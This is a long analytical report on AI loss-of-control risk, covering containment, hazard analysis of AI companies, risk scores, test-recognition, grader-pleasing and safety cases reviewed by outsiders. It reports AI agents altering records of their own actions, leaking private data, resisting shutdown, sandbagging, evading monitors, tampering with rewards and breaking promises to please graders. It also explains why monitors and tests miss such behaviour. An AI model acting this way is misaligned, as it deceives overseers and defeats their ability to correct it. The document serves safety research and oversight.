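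For harms like this, the developer has to block the action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it recognises one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it would probably not have recognised the tip, because Haiku was supposed to be on the web and was only filling in a form.

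### Whether the organisation can act in time

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long known that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an AI company that uses coding agents internally. It defines loss of control in this setting as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, tests or deployment in time to prevent serious harm.

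This definition requires more than an off switch. In July, OpenAI could halt its agents once it knew about them, but it had failed to constrain them, and stopping them could not undo the release of private data. Some of the records were false, which also made auditing harder.

Carlucci and colleagues use three established hazard analysis methods. With the first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, they checked companies' published safety frameworks and related reports and laws for gaps in who is responsible for what. They found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points. The documents cover sandboxes, monitoring and code review in much more detail than who runs them. For instance, they specify who can expand a model's deployment, but not who can cut it back, who has the authority to pause or restrict an agent's work, or who is responsible for reporting incidents.

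Testing a model cannot reveal such gaps, and OpenAI's account suggests they matter. One of its teams saw a warning sign in May, but the people responsible for the July outage did not know its significance. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis treats a company as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. The main problem here is delay, because a correct decision to stop an agent is useless if the harmful change has already gone through. Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring that takes 30 minutes can match the speed of agents. Another hazard is that safeguards may no longer match what the model can do. The July tests may be an example. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier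 training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and that the monitors did not cover the tests that led to the attack.

The last method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to study how small variations in everyday work add up. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of harmless changes may read the next one less carefully, and a team in a hurry may widen an agent's permissions and forget to narrow them again. Safeguards can weaken this way without anything breaking. Code review offers little protection against this, because reviewers judge each change separately and may not notice their combined effect.

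The study has clear limits. Carlucci and colleagues analysed an imaginary company pieced together from public documents, and they acknowledge that other analysts would probably produce a different list of hazards. A company may also have someone in charge of pausing agents without saying so in public, but it could easily disclose this and how long its last few stops took.

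## Testing for the conditions of losing control

How much a company must rely on containment depends on the model. A model that can't undermine human control, or never tries to, is much easier to contain, so developers test whether a model can undermine control and whether it tries to.

### Ability and inclination

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might ask it to break into a practice computer, giving it good tools, clear instructions and several attempts to see its best work. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might give an agent a task that it can't finish honestly and see whether it cheats. Coaching would spoil this result, because testers want to see the model's ordinary behaviour.

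Testers can prove that a model has a capability by getting it to succeed once, but if it fails, they may just not have found the right prompt. In tests of propensities, one bad act proves that the model sometimes behaves that way, but no number of good acts proves that it never will.

Neither capability tests nor propensity tests are enough alone. Capability tests, which trigger most of the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, can clear a model only while it is weak. Propensity tests are meant to show whether a stronger model would use its abilities to do harm, but a model's behaviour depends on its situation. In the shutdown experiments, some models stopped resisting when researchers made clear which instruction took priority. A weak model may also behave well only because it hasn't found a way to behave badly, and its successor might find one.

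A model's capabilities and propensities can be hard to separate. A model that deceives its testers shows that it is both able and inclined to deceive, but one that doesn't may lack either. Uuk and colleagues focused their review of the evidence on loss of control on capabilities, partly because they found little research on propensities.

### Three factors and 29 tasks

Huang and colleagues propose a score that combines both kinds of test. They took its three factors from criminology, which explains harmful conduct by a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. They split the factors into 13 aspects, which they measured with 29 tasks.

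| Factor | Aspects | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | See whether the model drops a settled answer once that answer threatens its survival |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyberattack skills, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Have the model repair real faults in software |
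| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Compare the model's answers when it thinks someone is monitoring it and when it doesn't |

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, and sandbagging means deliberately performing badly to hide an ability. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

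Each task gives a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score is more worrying. Huang and colleagues average the tasks within each aspect, then the aspects within each factor, and multiply the three results:

score = M × C × E

Suppose a model scores 0.4 for motive (M), 0.8 for capability (C) and 0.5 for evasion (E). Its overall score is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. If its developer then reduces evasion to 0.1, the overall score falls to 0.032, a fifth of what it was. A plain average would fall only from 0.57 to 0.43, because the high capability score would partly offset the lower evasion score. Multiplying makes more sense if a system needs all three to escape control.

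The score of 0.16 is useful only for comparing models and is not a probability. It would be near the top among the scores of the 13 models that Huang and colleagues tested, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

### Comparing the score with simulations

To test whether the score predicts anything, Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios in sealed-off computing environments and wrote 20 versions of each, for a total of 400 cases. The four groups of scenarios test whether models will extend their own abilities without permission, undermine rival AI systems, pursue hidden goals, or work together to get round restrictions. In one scenario, an agent runs short of memory on a shared computer and can either reduce its own workload or shut down another agent's program. A case counts as a failure only if the agent does the harmful thing and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, misses it.

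The correlation of 0.84 between score and failure rate is for the 13 models' overall results. When the researchers looked at each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, and within the four groups it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation in the overall results and 32% in the results by scenario. The score is therefore much better at showing which models fail more often than at showing in which scenarios a particular model will fail, which is mainly what a company choosing safeguards for one model would want to know.

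The separate factors also revealed differences that a capability test alone would not have shown. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion. The models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness but only 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage. Most could tell they were being monitored, but far fewer acted against it.

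The best evidence that the factors matter comes from an experiment on a single model, Qwen3.5-27B. Extra training aimed at the model's three worst motives cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect cut the rate to 30%, and doing both cut it to 22%, which is still high. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the factors and saw failures fall.

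### How far to trust the score

The correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models. If those models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because five of the models belong to the Qwen family and may share strengths and faults.

The paper tested no frontier models from late 2026. The most advanced were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although OpenAI had been selling Astra for about two months when the paper appeared. All the models scored low, so nobody knows what happens at 0.3 or 0.5, or which score should stop a release.

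A deeper problem is that the score and the simulations overlap. For the comparison across scenarios, the researchers scored each model on exactly the three aspects that each scenario combined, which may have made agreement more likely. Agreement was not guaranteed, though, because 22 of the 29 tasks are questions and answers, whereas the simulations involve agents using tools. In a better test, outsiders would write scenarios without seeing the aspects, and Huang and colleagues would publish the scores of new models before anyone ran the scenarios.

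Some scenarios also push the models strongly toward the behavior being tested. In one published example, the agent's instructions told it to keep a hidden copy of malicious software. An agent that does so is following an order, so its behavior reveals little about its own motives.

The failure rates depend on the monitor as well as the model. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose an older monitor, GPT-4.1, to imitate a weak system supervising a stronger one. A company with a better monitor should see fewer failures. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the agent had done the harmful thing. It had more help in that role, including a description of what to look for, but its blind spots could still affect both halves of the definition.

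Finally, one of the two curiosity tasks counts how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and treats more questions as more risk. But a system that checks what people want before acting is usually easier to control. Always asking would add 0.5 to a model's curiosity score and 0.1 to its motive score. Without that 0.1, the imaginary model above would score 0.12 instead of 0.16, though it would be no safer.

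### Rating the evidence itself

Uuk and colleagues asked how much the existing experiments prove, without testing any models themselves. They took eight properties that theorists consider important for loss of control, and three of the researchers then rated 19 studies on three kinds of validity.

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones, as a measure of situational awareness. But a model might recognise a public test only because it saw the questions in training, so the raters judged this study's construct validity insufficient.
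- **Content validity** is whether a test covers the whole of the property. To spread to other computers without help, a model would need to complete a long chain of steps, including obtaining resources and avoiding detection. The studies of self-replication tested parts of that chain.
- **External validity** is whether a result holds outside the experiment. Aengus Lynch and colleagues studied self-preservation by putting models in invented crises where only a harmful act would save their goal. Few real situations are so stark.

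The raters marked each kind of validity as reasonable, as a reason for caution or as insufficient. A single "insufficient" mark made a study's evidence "speculative", regardless of the result. Two "reasonable" marks, with none insufficient, made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. All other evidence was "weakly" plausible or implausible. No study received a "reasonable" mark for external validity.

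The table gives the overall judgement on each property and what that judgement would be if the raters were stricter or more generous. Some studies count under more than one property.

| Property | Results for / against | Judgement | Stricter rating | More generous rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
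| Learning the wrong goal | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
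| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence and does not mean "unlikely". For example, one of the studies behind the reward hacking judgement counts as evidence for the property even though it found models tampering with their own rewards in less than 1% of trials. If a perfect experiment had found the same rate, the rating would have been "highly plausible", even though the behaviour would have been just as rare.

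The ratings also depend partly on the raters' subjective judgement. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 marks. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though this figure is low partly because most of the marks were "caution", which makes chance agreement more likely. The positive judgement on strategic deception is the most robust, since it still holds under stricter rating.

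The larger problem is that the search for studies ended in August 2025, so all the models in them are more than a year old. For example, Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, but the newer models in Huang and colleagues' study scored higher on it than on sandbagging or sabotage. The two papers used different tests, so the later result doesn't show that the earlier verdict was wrong at the time, but it does make that verdict a poor guide to current models.

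The papers also disagree about whether anyone can yet combine the evidence. Uuk and colleagues refuse to combine their eight judgements into an estimate of loss of control, because nobody has validated a model of how the properties combine. Huang and colleagues' multiplication is one proposed model. By the review's standards, their study would probably do well on content validity because it covers 13 aspects, but less well on the other two kinds of validity because of the clarifying questions and invented scenarios. Their method is a promising way to rank AI models, but it is too weak to justify declaring one safe.

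### What a clean result shows

Suppose a model goes through a long series of tests and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

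| Independent trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | About one in a million | 1 |

The exact numbers of trials for the first three rows are 29, 299 and 2,995, according to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. Even after 300 tests without a failure, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still have 10,000 failures a day. Stricter limits require many more tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

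Existing tests are much smaller than this. The largest set that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed has 2,100 prompts, enough to put an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of harmful output. If a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a widely used set of 313 prompts will miss it 73% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. In the shutdown tests of October 2026, Fable 5 obeyed all 3,000 genuine requests on Terminal-Bench when it could check the signature. If those trials were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.1%. But the 3,000 tests used only 50 recordings. If the model's response depended entirely on the recording, there were only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 6%. The correct limit is somewhere between these two figures.

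Developers' own reports can be harder still to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined some of their zero and near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. One Anthropic result counted tasks, and the model had 30 attempts at each. Neither number can therefore be used directly in the formula. A reported 0% is even less useful without the number of trials, since it may have been rounded.

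The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which the model will be used, and that the model behaves the same way in both. If it behaves better in tests, three million trials without a failure put an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests.

### When a model recognises the test

Models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, some from tests and some from real users, and asked which were which. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three companies' families.

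Li and colleagues note that this is itself a capability test. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and may not act on it if it does. If it does act, the effect depends on the kind of test. In a propensity test, a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks the situation isn't real. In a capability test, it may use its knowledge of the test to score too high, or deliberately score too low (sandbagging). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case in which a frontier model deliberately submitted worse work than it could have, without saying so.

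*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how a safety claim can fail when a model behaves differently in tests than in use. The model schemes in 5% of tests, and the company's limit is 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, far over the limit the model appeared to meet.

Averaging over more situations doesn't show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in use. If testers mix test-like and realistic situations equally, a model that behaves well in every test but never in actual use will score 50%, and so will a model that behaves well half the time in both. Testers can distinguish the two models only by comparing results between the two settings.

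A model that finds an unknown security flaw during a test can find such flaws, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A claim that a model rarely does something is much less reliable, because the model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Tests are therefore better at revealing a dangerous ability than at establishing good behaviour, which makes it harder for a company to show that its model is safe to release.

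It is still unclear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested recent models on hazardous tasks, including some that involved controlling a simulated robot, and found no systematic effect overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did behave unsafely less often when it suspected a test (24% of attempts) than when it showed no suspicion (39%). The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have both looked like tests and been easier to refuse. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a test and that refusing might be correct, then decided that it was probably meant to follow the order, and did the unsafe thing.

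Other results are just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most a small effect. Models also sometimes recognize a test without saying so in their written reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic looked inside its models and found signs that they thought they were being tested in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Huang and colleagues used the same test to measure autonomy.

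### Models that please the grader

A model can also behave well in tests without recognising that it is being tested, if it has learned to aim for high scores. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automatic one, scores the model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

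Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

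A version from early in training broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version had also broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. So it was able to keep its promise, and usually did once it believed the grader wanted honesty. If it had recognised an honesty test as one, it might have broken its promise only 9% of the time, giving its developers little reason to worry.

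The same pattern appeared in morally unimportant choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, while the balance between users and developers changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions had just learned the documents better.

The evidence is limited to one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them. The documents may also have had unintended effects on the models. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to follow a known party's preferences, and the method usually identified that party. They also applied it to a Redwood Research model whose training had taught it to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards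 the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating makes a model more inclined to follow graders' preferences in general.

If this is right, the normal response to a bad test result may not work. A developer that catches a model lying usually trains it to stop. The model may become more honest, or it may learn that graders check for lying in situations like that one, and its scores improve either way. The same doubt applies to the extra training that reduced Qwen's failures in Huang and colleagues' simulations, because they measured the improvement only in simulations.

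Two proposals offer partial remedies. Li and colleagues want developers to publish, alongside each result, how easily models recognise the test that produced it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings, and claiming only what the comparison supports. The comparison works for everyday behaviour such as refusing requests, but some tasks exist only as tests and have no ordinary use to compare them with. Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the safety claim undetermined for those tasks.

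## Making the safety case and having outsiders review it

Before a company uses a model, someone has to explain why the model's test results, its training and the barriers around it are together enough to make it safe. A developer can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process, in which the developer writes a safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator then uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Safety cases spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly followed fixed design rules, which critics thought gave them little reason to work out how their own systems might fail. In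 Britain, the operator of a nuclear power station must now write a safety case for each stage of the plant's life, from design to decommissioning, and the regulator can refuse to let the next stage begin.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch an example for an AI model.

- The scope states which system the case covers and under what conditions. In the example, anyone with a free account can use the model. The developer allows for a year of better tools and prompting and a limited amount of further training, and has to write a new case after that.
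- The objective states what counts as safe enough. The example requires a chance below 1 in 10 million per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The arguments break the objective down into smaller claims that together imply it.
- The evidence supports those claims. It might include test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much better tools could make it.

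No developer could show from experience alone that a model meets this objective, because ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years of use without a disaster. The developer therefore has to infer it from the smaller claims. It also can't just show that it followed its frontier safety framework. If the framework allows the release of any model below a certain threshold, the developer has to explain in the safety case why models below that threshold are safe.

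Reviewers are supposed to treat a system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who wrote it had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An AI company whose models have not yet caused a disaster could easily make the same mistake. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

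### An example: a coding agent inside a company

Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent to work on the company's software. The safety case covers one version of the model, which will carry out a million tasks a year and can change the company's code and run it in a sandbox without internet access. The company aims to show that the chance of the agent causing severe harm, for instance by secretly disabling the company's security systems, is below 1 in 1,000 per year. It can argue that the agent could not cause such harm, that the agent would not try to, or that the company would prevent it.

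| Sub-claim | Evidence | Where the argument would break |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is unable to cause severe harm | It fails practice tasks that require long, covert work, even with good tools and coaching | Testers missed a better prompt, or several agents together can do what one cannot |
| The agent is unwilling to cause severe harm | It behaves well in 3,000 varied tests, some of which reward misconduct | It recognises the tests, or its real work includes situations that nobody tested |
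| The company would prevent severe harm | Staff stage 100 attacks in the role of a malicious agent, and the monitors catch 95 | The agent is better at hiding than the staff are, or nobody responds to an alert in time |

Even if the agent behaves in use exactly as it did in the tests, 3,000 clean results can't rule out one harmful attempt in every 1,000 tasks. That would be 1,000 attempts a year, and the monitors would miss about 50 of them. To meet the objective, the chance that a missed attempt succeeds in causing severe harm would have to be below

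0.001 / 50 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000. Only evidence that the agent is unable to do severe harm could support such a low figure. The good behaviour and the monitors look impressive in the table, but the argument still depends mainly on inability.

The calculation changes if the company withdraws the agent the first time the monitors catch it. On average, only about 0.05 attempts (0.05/0.95) would get through before the first catch, so the safety case could allow up to a 1 in 53 chance that a missed attempt causes severe harm. The company's response to an alert therefore changes the result by a factor of almost a thousand. But this assumes that the monitors are equally likely to catch every attempt, and an agent that found a blind spot could keep using it. It also assumes that the company would give up a valuable agent after one bad act, but OpenAI let its tests resume after the July 4 outage.

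Deciding what a safety case should cover can also be difficult. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system, usually including everything the designer controls. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too narrow, and the designer has to answer for things no designer could control if it is too wide. In this example, the boundary should include the monitors and the people who respond to them. But the agent edits the company's code, which may include the monitors' code, so the company could run a different system from the one it assessed. Long argues that engineers who apply their usual methods to advanced AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems.

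### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind sketched a safety case against scheming, which is when a model knowingly and covertly pursues aims its developer does not share. They reasoned that a model needs situational awareness and stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get round it, to scheme successfully. They wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If a model does badly enough on them, its developer can argue that it is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. None of the frontier models they tested reached a worrying level.

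A year and a half later, this argument would be much harder to make for the best models. OpenAI's Astra sometimes evaded monitors when the company told it to, and most of the models Huang and colleagues tested could tell when someone was monitoring them.

Another Google DeepMind group, led by Rohin Shah, set out two further lines of defence in 2025. Developers would train the model to be aligned, and would also monitor and restrict it in case the training had failed. The first corresponds to the claim that the model is unwilling to cause harm, and the second to the claim that the company would prevent it, so a company could use them once the model is able to cause harm. It is hard to produce evidence for these claims that is as strong as a model's failure on a capability test.

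### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

OpenAI published its guidelines for training on September 28, 2026, while work on its most capable models was on hold after the breach of September 20. The guidelines call for safety documentation but do not yet require full safety cases, which OpenAI treats as an "aspirational north star". The company also concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

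According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), the documentation has to cover three parts of the work.

- In alignment training, people and automated tools review the training data. Agents look for tasks on which a model could score well by cheating, and repair them. Researchers also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- For containment, staff have to secure both the sandbox and the research systems that host it, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses. They also have to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do during training, tests and internal use.
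- For monitoring, the company has to catch known kinds of misconduct reliably and set a deadline for responding to serious alerts. If nobody responds in time, training pauses automatically.

Several of these rules address failures from the summer. In July, for example, agents altered records of their own actions, and tamper-proof records would make that harder. The automatic pause is also a good default, because if an employee is busy or absent, training is delayed rather than left to run unwatched.

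The guidelines also try to keep a team from being the only judge of its own work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But these reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The dissent report may therefore add more than the extra vetoes, if its author has enough time and access to do more than comment on the training team's evidence.

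卜 reports that a leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this counts in the leader's performance review. Internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors must get enough access to check them. If someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case. After a serious incident, OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

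Most of these requirements concern what staff should do. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must be about outcomes, because a company can follow good procedures and still end up with an unsafe system. A team could review its data, strengthen its sandbox and answer every alert on time without showing that the remaining risk was acceptable. The documentation is still valuable, but OpenAI is right not to call it a safety case yet. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still introducing them internally and expected to revise them.

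### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published arguments about risk for longer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for later obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

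Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers the company's models as of July 15. The most capable was Model 2, an unreleased system. Staff already used it heavily to write software and produce training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, and attributed the change to the cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

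The argument about misalignment rests on eight claims. Six of them fit the same pattern as the coding agent example.

| Type of argument | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Unable | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| Unwilling | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| Unwilling | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely |
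| Unwilling | The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| Prevented | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
| Prevented | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model. Anthropic also judges that its own internal use is more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment, which strengthens the case for checking models before staff use them.

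Anthropic is noticeably less sure of its safeguards when a model is misaligned in every context and nobody knows. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that this is very unlikely. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it designed the training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It concludes from each of these alone that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is very unlikely.

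Combining evidence in this way is legitimate if the pieces are independent. Suppose hidden misalignment at first seemed as likely as not, and each of the four pieces of evidence divided the odds by three. Together they would cut the odds from 1:1 to 1:81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four had the same weakness, they might reduce the odds only once, leaving a probability of 25%. One such weakness could be that models behave well because they recognise tests, which would affect the assessments of earlier models as well as the current ones. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models get larger.

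The company has also had an argument from prevention fail unnoticed. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help guard against chemical and biological misuse, then revised an earlier risk rating. A safety case that relied on those classifiers during that time would have been wrong, even if the rest of its reasoning was sound.

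### METR's verdict

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

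METR had reached a similar verdict on a different part of the previous report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests had shown that the model could not do the work. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, which included a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

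In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low but did not accept that Anthropic had shown it. A decision-maker might not care about the difference when the model is weak, but it matters more later, because an argument that didn't support the conclusion for one model can't be reused for the next.

### Why inability is a temporary argument

Showing that a model is unable to cause severe harm requires an upper limit on its abilities, which testers are finding harder to set. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit from the results. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions or chose poor measures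 of success. But a developer could reasonably expect the next model to make such mistakes less often.

The evidence for the other claims also weakens as models become more capable. If a model is bad at deception, its good behaviour in tests is probably genuine, and staff who play a malicious agent are probably harder to catch than the model would be. Neither assumption is safe if the model is better at deception than the people testing it.

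Suppose a weak model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. If it is able, there is a 10% chance that it would try, and if it tries, a 20% chance that it would get past the safeguards. The overall risk is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. If a successor is certainly able, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 50. But if the developer also has to admit that the successor might be hiding its aims and evading the monitors, the last two figures might rise to 20% and 50%. The risk is then 1 in 10, which is 500 times the original figure. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't keep its old evidence about safeguards and simply delete the claim of inability.

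Automated research could bring this point closer. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI sped it up, as an early warning that recursive self-improvement may be becoming dangerous. In its August report, Anthropic judged that this doubling had not happened, although with less confidence than before. METR had access to much of the same evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

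Timing is also a problem. METR published its review of the misalignment argument on October 20, more than three months after the date the argument covered. By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Because companies will be under strong pressure to continue, Westover expects reviewers to approve complicated arguments on unprincipled grounds, and dangerous work to go ahead with "a stamp of approval". Westover also thinks that a rule tied to deployment takes effect too late, since someone could steal a model, or the recipe for it, before the company deploys it.

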